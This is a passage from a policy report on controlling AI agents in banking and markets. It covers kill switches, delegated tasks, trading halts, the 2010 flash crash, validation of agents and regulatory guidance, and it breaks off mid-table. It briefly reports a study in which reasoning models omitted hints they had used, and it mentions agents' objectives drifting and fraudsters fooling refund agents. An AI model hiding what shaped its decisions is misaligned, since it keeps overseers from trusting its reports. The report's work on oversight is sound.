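EU trading rules address a similar problem. A firm may give a client direct access to the market, and that client may pass the access on to its own clients. The firm must then be able to tell the order flows of those indirect clients apart, even if it does not know who they are. A bank could likewise give every sub-agent its own identifier and a key that stops working when the bank revokes the parent agent's key. It could then stop one sub-agent or the whole group.

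Agents also hand tasks to other systems. The refund agent might schedule a payment for the next morning, or ask a supplier's agent to collect documents from a customer. Those tasks would continue after the bank stopped the refund agent. The bank therefore needs a list of every task the agent has handed over. Its own systems should also check that the agent's authority is valid both when they accept a task and when they carry it out.

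A stock exchange can cancel an order that has not yet traded, but a firm cannot take back an email that a customer has read, and an instant payment may be just as hard to recover. A bank can delay such actions so that it has time to cancel them. If it holds every refund for ten minutes, and can detect a fault and stop the agent within that time, it can cancel all the bad refunds. Customers would hardly notice this wait, though it would be unacceptable for a card payment in a shop.

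Speed makes agents harder to stop. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' warning at the February meeting that agents may make decisions too quickly for existing escalation procedures and kill switches. Some members questioned whether the risks differed from those of algorithmic trading. Knight's router was fast enough to cause a disaster without AI. The larger difference is probably the range of systems an agent can reach, because each one may need its own way to block and cancel the agent's actions.

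### How well prepared US banks are

Crosman's June 2026 article, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, covers a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. The headline overstates the survey's findings.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April, at banks with assets ranging from under $1 billion to over $50 billion. It asked them in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Regulatory reporting for AI failures was chosen by 37.83% and model kill-switch protocols by 34.35%, about 72% in total. The other two options were customer remediation and preparedness for adversarial attacks.

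The survey required respondents to name their bank's weakest area, even if its kill switch was excellent, and someone at a bank without a kill switch might have chosen reporting. Random answers would have put about half of the total on any two of the four options. The survey therefore suggests that bankers consider reporting and kill switches weaker than the other two areas, but it cannot show how many banks lack either. Wolters Kluwer (2026) may have added to the confusion by describing the 34.35% in a press release as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

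Duffus and May, who both work for Wolters Kluwer, write that few banks have settled who can take their riskiest AI systems offline, what conditions should trigger that decision, and who must explain the failure to the regulator. They give no figures for this, but a bank can easily check whether it has settled these three questions.

### Keeping the service running

If the bank switches off its refund agent for a day, some customers wait longer for their money. Switching off an agent that processes payments could delay people's wages. In February, some members of the Consortium asked whether kill switches could disrupt critical functions. The Bank of England's minutes, which record members' views and do not indicate future policy, give the example of a kill switch that shuts off a system and so impedes payments across the financial system. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since called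 for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Duffus and May answer the concern by treating the fallback as part of the kill switch. If managers know that stopping the agent will also stop an essential service, they may hesitate to do it, and then the switch "exists only on paper". A bank should decide in advance whether employees, fixed rules, a reduced service or another system will take over, and test the arrangement.

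The refund bank can work out how long its fallback would last. Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 daily refunds are for small fees that the bank charged twice. A fixed rule can match the two charges and pay those refunds without a language model. Employees would need three minutes for each of the other 600, which is a day's work for five people. If the bank can spare only two, they can handle 240 a day and the backlog grows by 360. The bank can decide how large a backlog it will accept and arrange more staff before the backlog gets that large.

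Employees who have not handled refunds for a year will probably take longer than three minutes, so they should occasionally work a day without the agent. The fallback also should not depend on the model that failed.

The bank can often avoid a complete shutdown. In this case it could block refunds of the renamed fee and let the agent continue with everything else, much as a trading firm can withdraw only some of its orders. If the bank does not know where the fault is, it should stop the whole agent and restore its functions one at a time.

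A bank that stops an agent may need outside help to keep some services running. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but the same arrangement could help customers of a bank that had to stop an essential agent. It would help less if both banks relied on the same supplier. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

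## Pausing a whole market when many agents fail together

A firm's limits and kill switch act only on its own orders. Suppose 100 fund managers each have an AI agent that may sell up to $10 million of shares an hour. Bad news breaks, and every agent tries to sell its full $10 million at once. No agent has exceeded its limit, so no firm has a reason to stop its agent, but the market receives $1 billion of sell orders. If buyers want only $200 million of shares near the current price, the price has to fall until it attracts enough buyers for the rest.

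The danger depends on how alike the agents are. Say each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of treating a certain news item as a reason to sell. If they decide independently, about 10 will sell, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in a thousand. If they all run on the same model and always reach the same conclusion, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will sell, and otherwise none will. Average sales are $100 million in both cases. A firm that tested only its own agent could not tell which case it was in.

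Exchanges deal with this through circuit breakers, preset rules that pause trading for everyone when a threshold is crossed.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, reconstructed what followed in a joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

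The fund company used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts through manual trading and several algorithms.

Volume turned out to be a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster, a loop that *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies as the source of the crash. A simplified model shows how sensitive the loop is. Let *B* be the contracts that other people would trade each minute anyway, and let each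 contract the algorithm sells add *m* contracts to the volume, counting the first sale and every resale. Then:

**next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *m* × this minute's sales)**

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, so that *m* is 1, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. They settle at about 1,640 if *m* is 5 and at 9,000 if *m* is 10. If *m* is above 11, sales keep growing. A limit on price, or on contracts sold per minute, would have broken the loop.

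*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the three days before, when 15 of them accounted for 34% of the volume. Each kept its holdings small, which is a sensible limit for any one firm, but because they all did so, together they had accumulated only about 3,300 contracts before they began to sell. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling for their own reasons, including the fund company, sold about 80,000 contracts net, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000.

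By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Duffy (2010), testifying to Congress for the exchange operator CME Group, said the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts.

At 2:45:28 CME's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could be filled. The software was designed to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Buy orders accumulated while selling pressure eased. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose, even though the fund company's algorithm kept selling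 until 2:51.

That last detail is the best evidence that the pause helped, because the price recovered while the original seller was still in the market. But this is a single case, and the price had already fallen so far that buyers might have returned without a pause.

The pause also applied only to futures. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Those stops worked as intended, but together they removed most of the buyers from some stocks. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, some at a cent or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The rules at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index to halt the whole market, and it fell just over 9%, so no market-wide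 halt took effect.

*Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), concluded that "there was no one culprit". US prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, whom the joint report had not mentioned. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with large orders he intended to cancel. An advantage of a circuit breaker is that it can act before anyone identifies the cause.

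### How US halts and price bands work now

After 2010, regulators and exchanges lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and added price bands for individual stocks. Both sets of rules took effect in 2013.

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. |
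| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Single-stock price band | A large company's share price stays at the edge of its band, usually 5% either side of its recent average, for 15 seconds | All exchanges stop trading that stock for at least five minutes |

The price band, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, first blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price. If that average over the last five minutes is $50, nobody can trade the stock below $47.50 or above $52.50. Trading can continue inside the band. If the price falls to the bottom of the band, trading pauses only if buyers don't appear within 15 seconds. After a pause, the exchange that lists the stock holds an auction, which collects the waiting orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. Smaller companies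 and low-priced stocks have wider bands.

CME Group's share-index futures follow the same three thresholds, with 10-minute halts at the first two, according to its *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. At night, when the stock exchanges are closed, CME pauses a futures contract for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

CME also still uses pauses of a few seconds. They took effect several times in share-index futures on April 9, 2025, after the US government announced a suspension of tariffs, according to a technical example published by Interactive Brokers. Prices were rising sharply, and a sudden rise, like a sudden fall, can leave a market short of people willing to trade.

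### Whether halts calm a market

The US halts had their first real test in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

| Date | Time the S&P 500 had fallen 7% | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed on schedule each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. On three of the four days, it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts are meant to let buyers and sellers find each other, whatever the price, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe what those days would have been like without a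 halt.

China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of the restart. On January 7, the market closed for the day after less than 15 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

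The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second one locked them in. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The regulator said that the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had drawn prices towards the threshold.

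Economists call this pull the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with a halt mathematically and found that prices became more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. The evidence from real markets is less clear. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) studied futures on Japanese shares that traded in both Osaka and Singapore. They found no magnet effect in Osaka, which had the stricter limits, but trading moved to Singapore as prices approached Osaka's limits.

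Pausing trading in one security can disrupt the pricing of others. On August 24, 2015, the US price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, by the SEC staff's count. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but this is hard when some of those shares, or the fund itself, cannot trade.

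There is less evidence for very short pauses. In December 2018 CME paused falling share-index futures several times for ten seconds and said this had prevented "even harder moves", according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). CME did not compare the day with a similar one without pauses. Overall, the record supports halts with widely spaced thresholds and a quick restart much more than it supports closing a market for the day.

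### What Breeden and Bailey said about AI agents

In a speech on June 30, 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could herd, responding alike to the same prompts or triggers and amplifying volatility when markets are under stress. She thought this more likely if agents' objectives drifted from the ones they were given. She also noted that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had similarly said on April 1 that firms were not yet using agents in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, but that this could change quickly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

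Breeden listed several questions that simulations could help answer, but she did not propose a new circuit breaker. One question was whether markets need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Another was whether designers could build public policy objectives into trading agents' goals. She considered it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. A market-wide halt does not need one, because it responds to prices regardless of who or what placed the orders.

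Andrew Bailey's article of September 30 addressed a different problem, the growing role of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in improving themselves. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a sensible starting point is rigorous model testing", before and after deployment, so that people can intervene effectively. He thought a formal regulatory framework might come later but was the wrong place to begin. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) describes his request as a call for an agreed way to test self-improving models and intervene in them.

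Popowicz's headline loosely paraphrased this as an "AI kill switch". The remarks Ingham and Lyon quote are about being able to intervene in a model, and they contain no proposal to stop trading. The headline of The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) is closer to the governor's point. The testing he wants might reveal that a model is prone to sell in a panic, but it would not show how many firms had given that model money to manage.

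### What simulations of trading agents can show

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is starting to study how agents behave as a group. *Project Logos*, launched on June 4, 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to examine how agents amplify stress and to test interventions. The launch documents contain no results.

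Two earlier sets of experiments give some idea of what Logos might find. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a classic laboratory market where people tend to create bubbles and crashes. Traders buy and sell an asset whose true value they can work out. In some runs every trader was a copy of the same model, and in others several models competed. The models generally traded near the true value and produced only mild bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

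For *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated older experiments on herding with language models as the participants. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier participants had done. The models relied more on their own clue than people did, and so followed the crowd less. The researchers could still make them herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in a situation where following others was the profitable choice. A firm would probably give a trading agent a similar instruction.

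These results are only partly reassuring, because agents that ignore the crowd can still sell together if they are copies of the same agent. The 100 agents at the start of this section never looked at one another, but they sold together because they reasoned in the same way from the same news. The lack of variety that Henning and colleagues found would make that more likely.

We can't tell from these experiments how often this would happen in a real market. The true value was known in Henning's market, but in a crash nobody is sure what shares are worth. Real funds also borrow money, and a lender can force them to sell even when their agent recommends holding. Funds buy different data and write different prompts, which could make their agents less alike than copies in a laboratory. Central banks could learn more by asking firms which models their trading agents use and how much money each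 agent controls. A simulation could then at least start with a realistic mix of agents.

Pauses may also work differently when agents do most of the trading. The five-second pause in 2010 gave other traders' programs enough time to enter buy orders, but it was too short for most people to think. If the other programs are copies of those that are selling, a pause that short may bring in few new buyers. A 15-minute halt gives people time to decide that the agents are wrong. Agents might also strengthen the magnet effect, since each can calculate how close the market is to a public threshold and try to sell before the others.

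### What a market-wide pause needs

A halt stops agents' orders from trading without anyone having to switch off the agents. This is a considerable advantage because agents can run across many platforms and countries with "no single physical 'off-switch'", as *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) points out in a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. But for a halt to work, all the trading must pass through one venue, or through several that stop together. If one venue stays open, agents can send their orders there, as traders did when they moved from Osaka to Singapore. US share and futures markets avoid much of this problem by coordinating their halts.

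The second requirement is a measure of trouble that everyone can see and nobody can easily dispute. US shares have the S&P 500, but payments have no equivalent. If the refund agents at 50 banks misread the same new consumer rule, each bank would see only its own rise in refunds, and no price would fall. A payment system operator could count refunds across all the banks, but it would need to know which refunds were started by agents. It would also need a threshold for distinguishing a shared fault from a busy day after Christmas, and there is little past data for setting one.

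Finally, the people affected have to be able to wait. Most shareholders can wait 15 minutes to sell. Waiting is harder for a fund that has to repay a lender by noon, and a family whose wages are stuck in a paused payment system may be unable to buy food. In a power grid, one failure can set off others within seconds, and operators cannot pause everyone's electricity use while they decide how to respond.

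Waiting is easier when people know how long it will last. In November 2025, a data-centre glitch blacked out CME's markets in shares, bonds, commodities and currencies overnight (Pringle, 2025, *Futures and Treasuries markets on CME blacked out overnight*). Traders could not use those markets to reduce their risks, and unlike a 15-minute halt, the outage had no preset end.

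## Testing and monitoring the model behind the agent

Limits, kill switches and trading halts respond to what an agent is doing at the time. They do little about a refund agent that has misread the bank's policy since its first day, so that 5% of the refunds it pays are wrong. Banks look for that kind of error through model risk management, which they developed for statistical models. They list their models, rank them by how serious the consequences of an error would be, test the reasoning behind each one and compare its predictions with what happened. People outside the development team challenge the results, and the bank then monitors the model and controls any changes to it.

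### How a bank checks a credit model

Credit models suit this procedure well. The model in this example estimates the chance that someone who borrows about €10,000 will default within a year, and the bank uses the estimate to approve loans and set interest rates.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, with its purpose, owner, data and version. It then ranks the model by materiality. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the joint US guidance of April 2026, bases materiality on the model's purpose and on how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. A model that prices €100 million of loans ranks high. If a model forecasts queues at branches, the bank might only keep it in the inventory, monitor it and check whether anyone has begun to use it for something important.

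Validators test the reasoning behind the model by asking why each input should predict default and whether the data suit the purpose. The bank fitted this model to applicants it had accepted, so the model may be inaccurate for the kind it used to reject. The validators also fit the model without the most recent year of loans and see how well it predicts defaults on those loans.

A year after launch, the bank can compare the estimates with the outcomes of 10,000 loans:

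| Risk group | Loans | Estimated chance of default | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 57 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 131 |
| High | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 152 |

The model works well for the two safer groups. In the riskiest group, if borrowers default independently, the number of defaults should usually be within about 20 of the expected 100. Defaults are not independent in a recession, so the validators check whether unemployment rose during the year, and find that it did not. If the bank loses €6,000 on each default, the 52 defaults above the expected number cost it about €312,000.

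A validator from outside the development team finds the cause. The model takes an applicant's income from a single month's bank statement, which can badly overstate the annual income of people with irregular earnings. The developers would rather wait for the next scheduled rebuild to fix this. The Federal Reserve guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get things changed. The validator can insist that an employee decide every application in the riskiest group until the developers have fixed the income measure. The challenge would be much weaker if the validator needed the head of lending's consent to object.

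Defaults take months to appear, so the bank also monitors faster signals, such as a rise in the share of applicants whom the model puts in the riskiest group. When the developers finish the new version, the bank runs the old and new versions on the same past applications and examines every case where their decisions differ. The validator approves the new version before the bank switches to it. Under the guidance, a bank may use a model before validation is complete in an urgent case, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

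### What is different about an agent

The bank can add the refund agent to the same inventory, rank it and appoint someone to challenge it, but comparing its work with outcomes is much harder. The credit model produces one number, and a year later the borrower has either defaulted or not. The refund agent reads a complaint, opens records, looks up the policy, decides on an amount, requests a payment and writes to the customer. The refund may be correct even if the agent opened another customer's records. A person also has to work out what the right refund was, because no later event will show it.

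Long tasks also leave more room for error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes only about 90% of ten-step tasks without a mistake.

A language model behaves differently when its prompt, tools or documents change. An employee who rewrites the bank's refund policy may change the agent's behaviour without touching any software. The inventory entry should therefore list the prompt, tools and documents as well as the model version, so the bank knows when to retest.

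Past records are less useful for testing agents than for testing credit models. A bank can run a new credit model on last year's applications because the applicants' details don't depend on the model. But if a new refund agent asks a customer something the old one never asked, the records contain no answer, and testers have to simulate the rest of the conversation.

The supplier of the language model may also change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, on the same tasks. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version added formatting marks around its code. A person would hardly notice the marks, but a program that expected plain code would fail. A bank can ask its supplier for a fixed version and for enough notice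 to test the replacement before that version is withdrawn.

An agent's explanations can leave out information that influenced its decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into exam questions. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but a bank shouldn't assume that a newer model's explanations are complete. Validators can learn more by changing one fact that should not matter, such as the customer's name, and checking whether the refund changes than by reading the agent's explanations.

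### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

A bank might want evidence that its agent makes fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank needs enough trials that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

**(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995**

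About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. The bank needs more trials if it sees a failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

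An employee who spends three minutes on each refund would need 150 hours to check 3,000 of them, or 25 days at six hours a day. The bank could manage that once, but the trials are evidence only about the version it tested. If the supplier replaced its model every month, the bank would have to repeat the work each time. The bank would probably run a short test after small changes and the full test only for a new model or a new tool.

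The bank should fix the number of trials in advance. An agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the bank ran the test ten times without improving the agent, the agent would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The trials must also resemble real use. The agent might handle every fee complaint correctly but get one in 20 complaints about cancelled flights wrong. If flights are 2% of refunds, it fails once in 1,000 refunds overall, or twice a day. A test using only fee complaints would miss these failures, however long it was. So would 3,000 trials of ten easy complaints repeated 300 times each, because repeating a complaint reveals little about how the agent handles others. The bank can avoid both problems by drawing test cases at random from recent complaints.

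Random sampling doesn't help much against fraud. A fraudster looks for wording that fools the agent and then keeps using it, so a failure that is rare among honest customers may become common within hours. The bank needs separate tests in which skilled people try to deceive the agent.

Even a good result leaves some risk. A bank can tolerate two wrong refunds a day when it caps each one at €1,000. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that could empty a customer's savings account in one transfer.

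### Testing the whole sequence of actions

Researchers have built simulated workplaces to test agents on complete tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with how it should look if the agent had handled the request correctly. Testers don't need to prescribe the steps, since two agents can ask different questions and reach the same result.

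They also ran each task several times. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts was below 25%. Newer models do much better, but the measure is still useful because a bank has to treat identical complaints alike, and an average score may not show whether an agent gives a customer a refund on Monday and refuses the same complaint on Tuesday.

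Comparing databases misses actions that don't change the data, such as reading another customer's records. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) examined the actions themselves. They used one language model to imitate the tools, so they could test how an agent handled a bank transfer without building a copy of the bank's system. Another model then read the complete sequence of actions and judged whether it was risky. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it identified could happen in reality. The safest agent failed in about 24% of the 144 test cases, but the researchers designed those cases to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary work.

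Nearly a third of the flagged failures were unrealistic, so a bank could use a similar judge to choose cases for people to read, but shouldn't rely on its score alone. The bank can test some parts of a sequence of actions with fixed rules. For instance, a program can search the log for cases where the agent opened records unrelated to the complaint, requested a refund before looking up the original charge, or promised the customer money before the payment system had accepted the refund.

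The bank could then run the agent alongside its employees on live complaints, which provide a realistic mix of cases, without the power to pay customers or write to them. If employees make one mistake in 100 cases, many of their disagreements with the agent will be their own fault, so someone has to investigate each disagreement. When the agent and the employee make the same mistake, nobody notices, so a second employee should review a sample of the cases on which they agree.

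### How US guidance came to exclude agents

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. Its replacement, dated April 17, 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC), lets the timing vary with the model and its use. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

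SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers neither the refund agent nor the fixed rules that decide whether its refunds go through. It would cover a statistical fraud score used in those rules, or a credit model that an agent uses as a tool.

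The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to supervision, because the general expectations about risk management and governance apply to them. Those expectations don't specify how a validator should test an agent or how much testing is enough.

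In April, the agencies promised a request for information, but it was still only planned on July 9, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by the economics consultancy CRA. The OCC's November framework covers agents, but only at banks that the OCC supervises.

The American Banker commentator who objected that bankers would have to sort out agents for themselves cited a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. That percentage is weak evidence of the risk to banks, because it starts from the year before ChatGPT's release, when there were probably few such lawsuits. The stronger criticism is that, without a common standard, a validator who wants 3,000 trials has little to cite against a manager who thinks 100 are enough.

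The agencies could defend the exclusion by citing their own definition of a model, as well as the newness of agents. SR 26-2 is about methods that produce estimates, and a bank that applied it literally to an agent might write a long report on the language model without testing the agent's actions. But the agencies could have kept agents under the parts of the guidance that transfer easily, such as the inventory, the ranking and independent challenge. This would have put little burden on banks, since the guidance isn't enforceable.

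### Singapore's guidelines cover agents

On October 7, 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), under the guidelines firms should strengthen oversight with clear accountability, manage risks throughout an AI system's life and from third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents.

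MAS is phasing the guidelines in, as Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reports:

| Date | Sections | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| October 7, 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls over the life cycle, and the firm's capability |

The order makes sense because a firm cannot decide how thoroughly to test an agent until it has listed and ranked that agent. The order also means a bank could launch an agent in late 2027 and have another year before MAS expects it to meet the section on testing and monitoring.

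Law firms' accounts of the November 2025 draft give more detail on what those sections may involve. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft ranked AI uses partly by their complexity and by how much a financial firm relied on them, including how much autonomy it had granted them. An agent that pays refunds would therefore rank above one that uses the same language model to draft letters for employees. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists evaluation and testing, monitoring, and change management among the draft's controls. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* says the draft also called for contingency plans for high-risk uses.

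Under MAS's final guidelines, a firm is accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a supplier replaced a bank's language model overnight and wrong refunds followed, the bank would still be accountable for them. A bank therefore has a reason to negotiate for notice of changes before signing the contract.

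Firms also have an industry handbook, which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed with MAS. MAS published it with case studies on March 20, 2026. It covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. Its four parts correspond to those of the draft guidelines, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. A bank that wants to start before 2027 can use the handbook but should check it against the final guidelines.

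MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS may take a departure into account when it assesses a firm's overall risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than SR 26-2. Singapore has gone further than the United States in saying that firms must manage the risks of agents, but it has not settled how firms should validate an agent. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agents would be useful.

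### The UK and Canada

The UK and Canada have kept broad definitions of a model that do not exclude agents. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 17, 2024, includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover systems that produce text or decisions as well as those that produce estimates. It applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out smaller UK banks without that permission. It expects each bank it covers to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

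Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of all sizes, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. Both texts set out principles and leave the choice of tests to the firm, so neither specifies how many trials an agent needs.

A bank that ran the same refund agent in New York, London, Toronto and Singapore would face different expectations in each city, although the agent would make the same mistakes everywhere. The cheapest approach is probably to validate the agent once, to the strictest of the four standards, and then repeat only the trials that depend on local complaints and refund rules.

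## How to judge whether a control will work outside finance

Finance's controls suit the refund agent because a refund is a sum of money, it can leave only through the bank's payment system, and the customer can usually wait for it. An agent in another industry may take actions with none of these features. Seven conditions help predict whether a control will still work there. They are this report's own synthesis of the cases in earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted them as a test.

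### The seven conditions

1. **Harm adds up in one unit.** The bank can total its wrong refunds in euros.
2. **Actions pass a control point outside the agent.** The payment system checks every refund before money moves.
3. **Waiting does little damage.** Few customers suffer if a refund arrives an hour late.
4. **Stopping is safe.** Employees and fixed rules can take over the refunds.
5. **Mistakes can be reversed or compensated.** The bank can ask for a wrong refund back, and can pay a customer whom the agent underpaid.
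6. **Outcomes appear soon and often.** The agent makes 2,000 refunds a day, and an employee can check any of them against the policy within minutes.
7. **A licensed firm answers to a supervisor.** The bank's regulator can question it, fine it or restrict its business.

Each control depends on only some of these:

| Control | Conditions it needs | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
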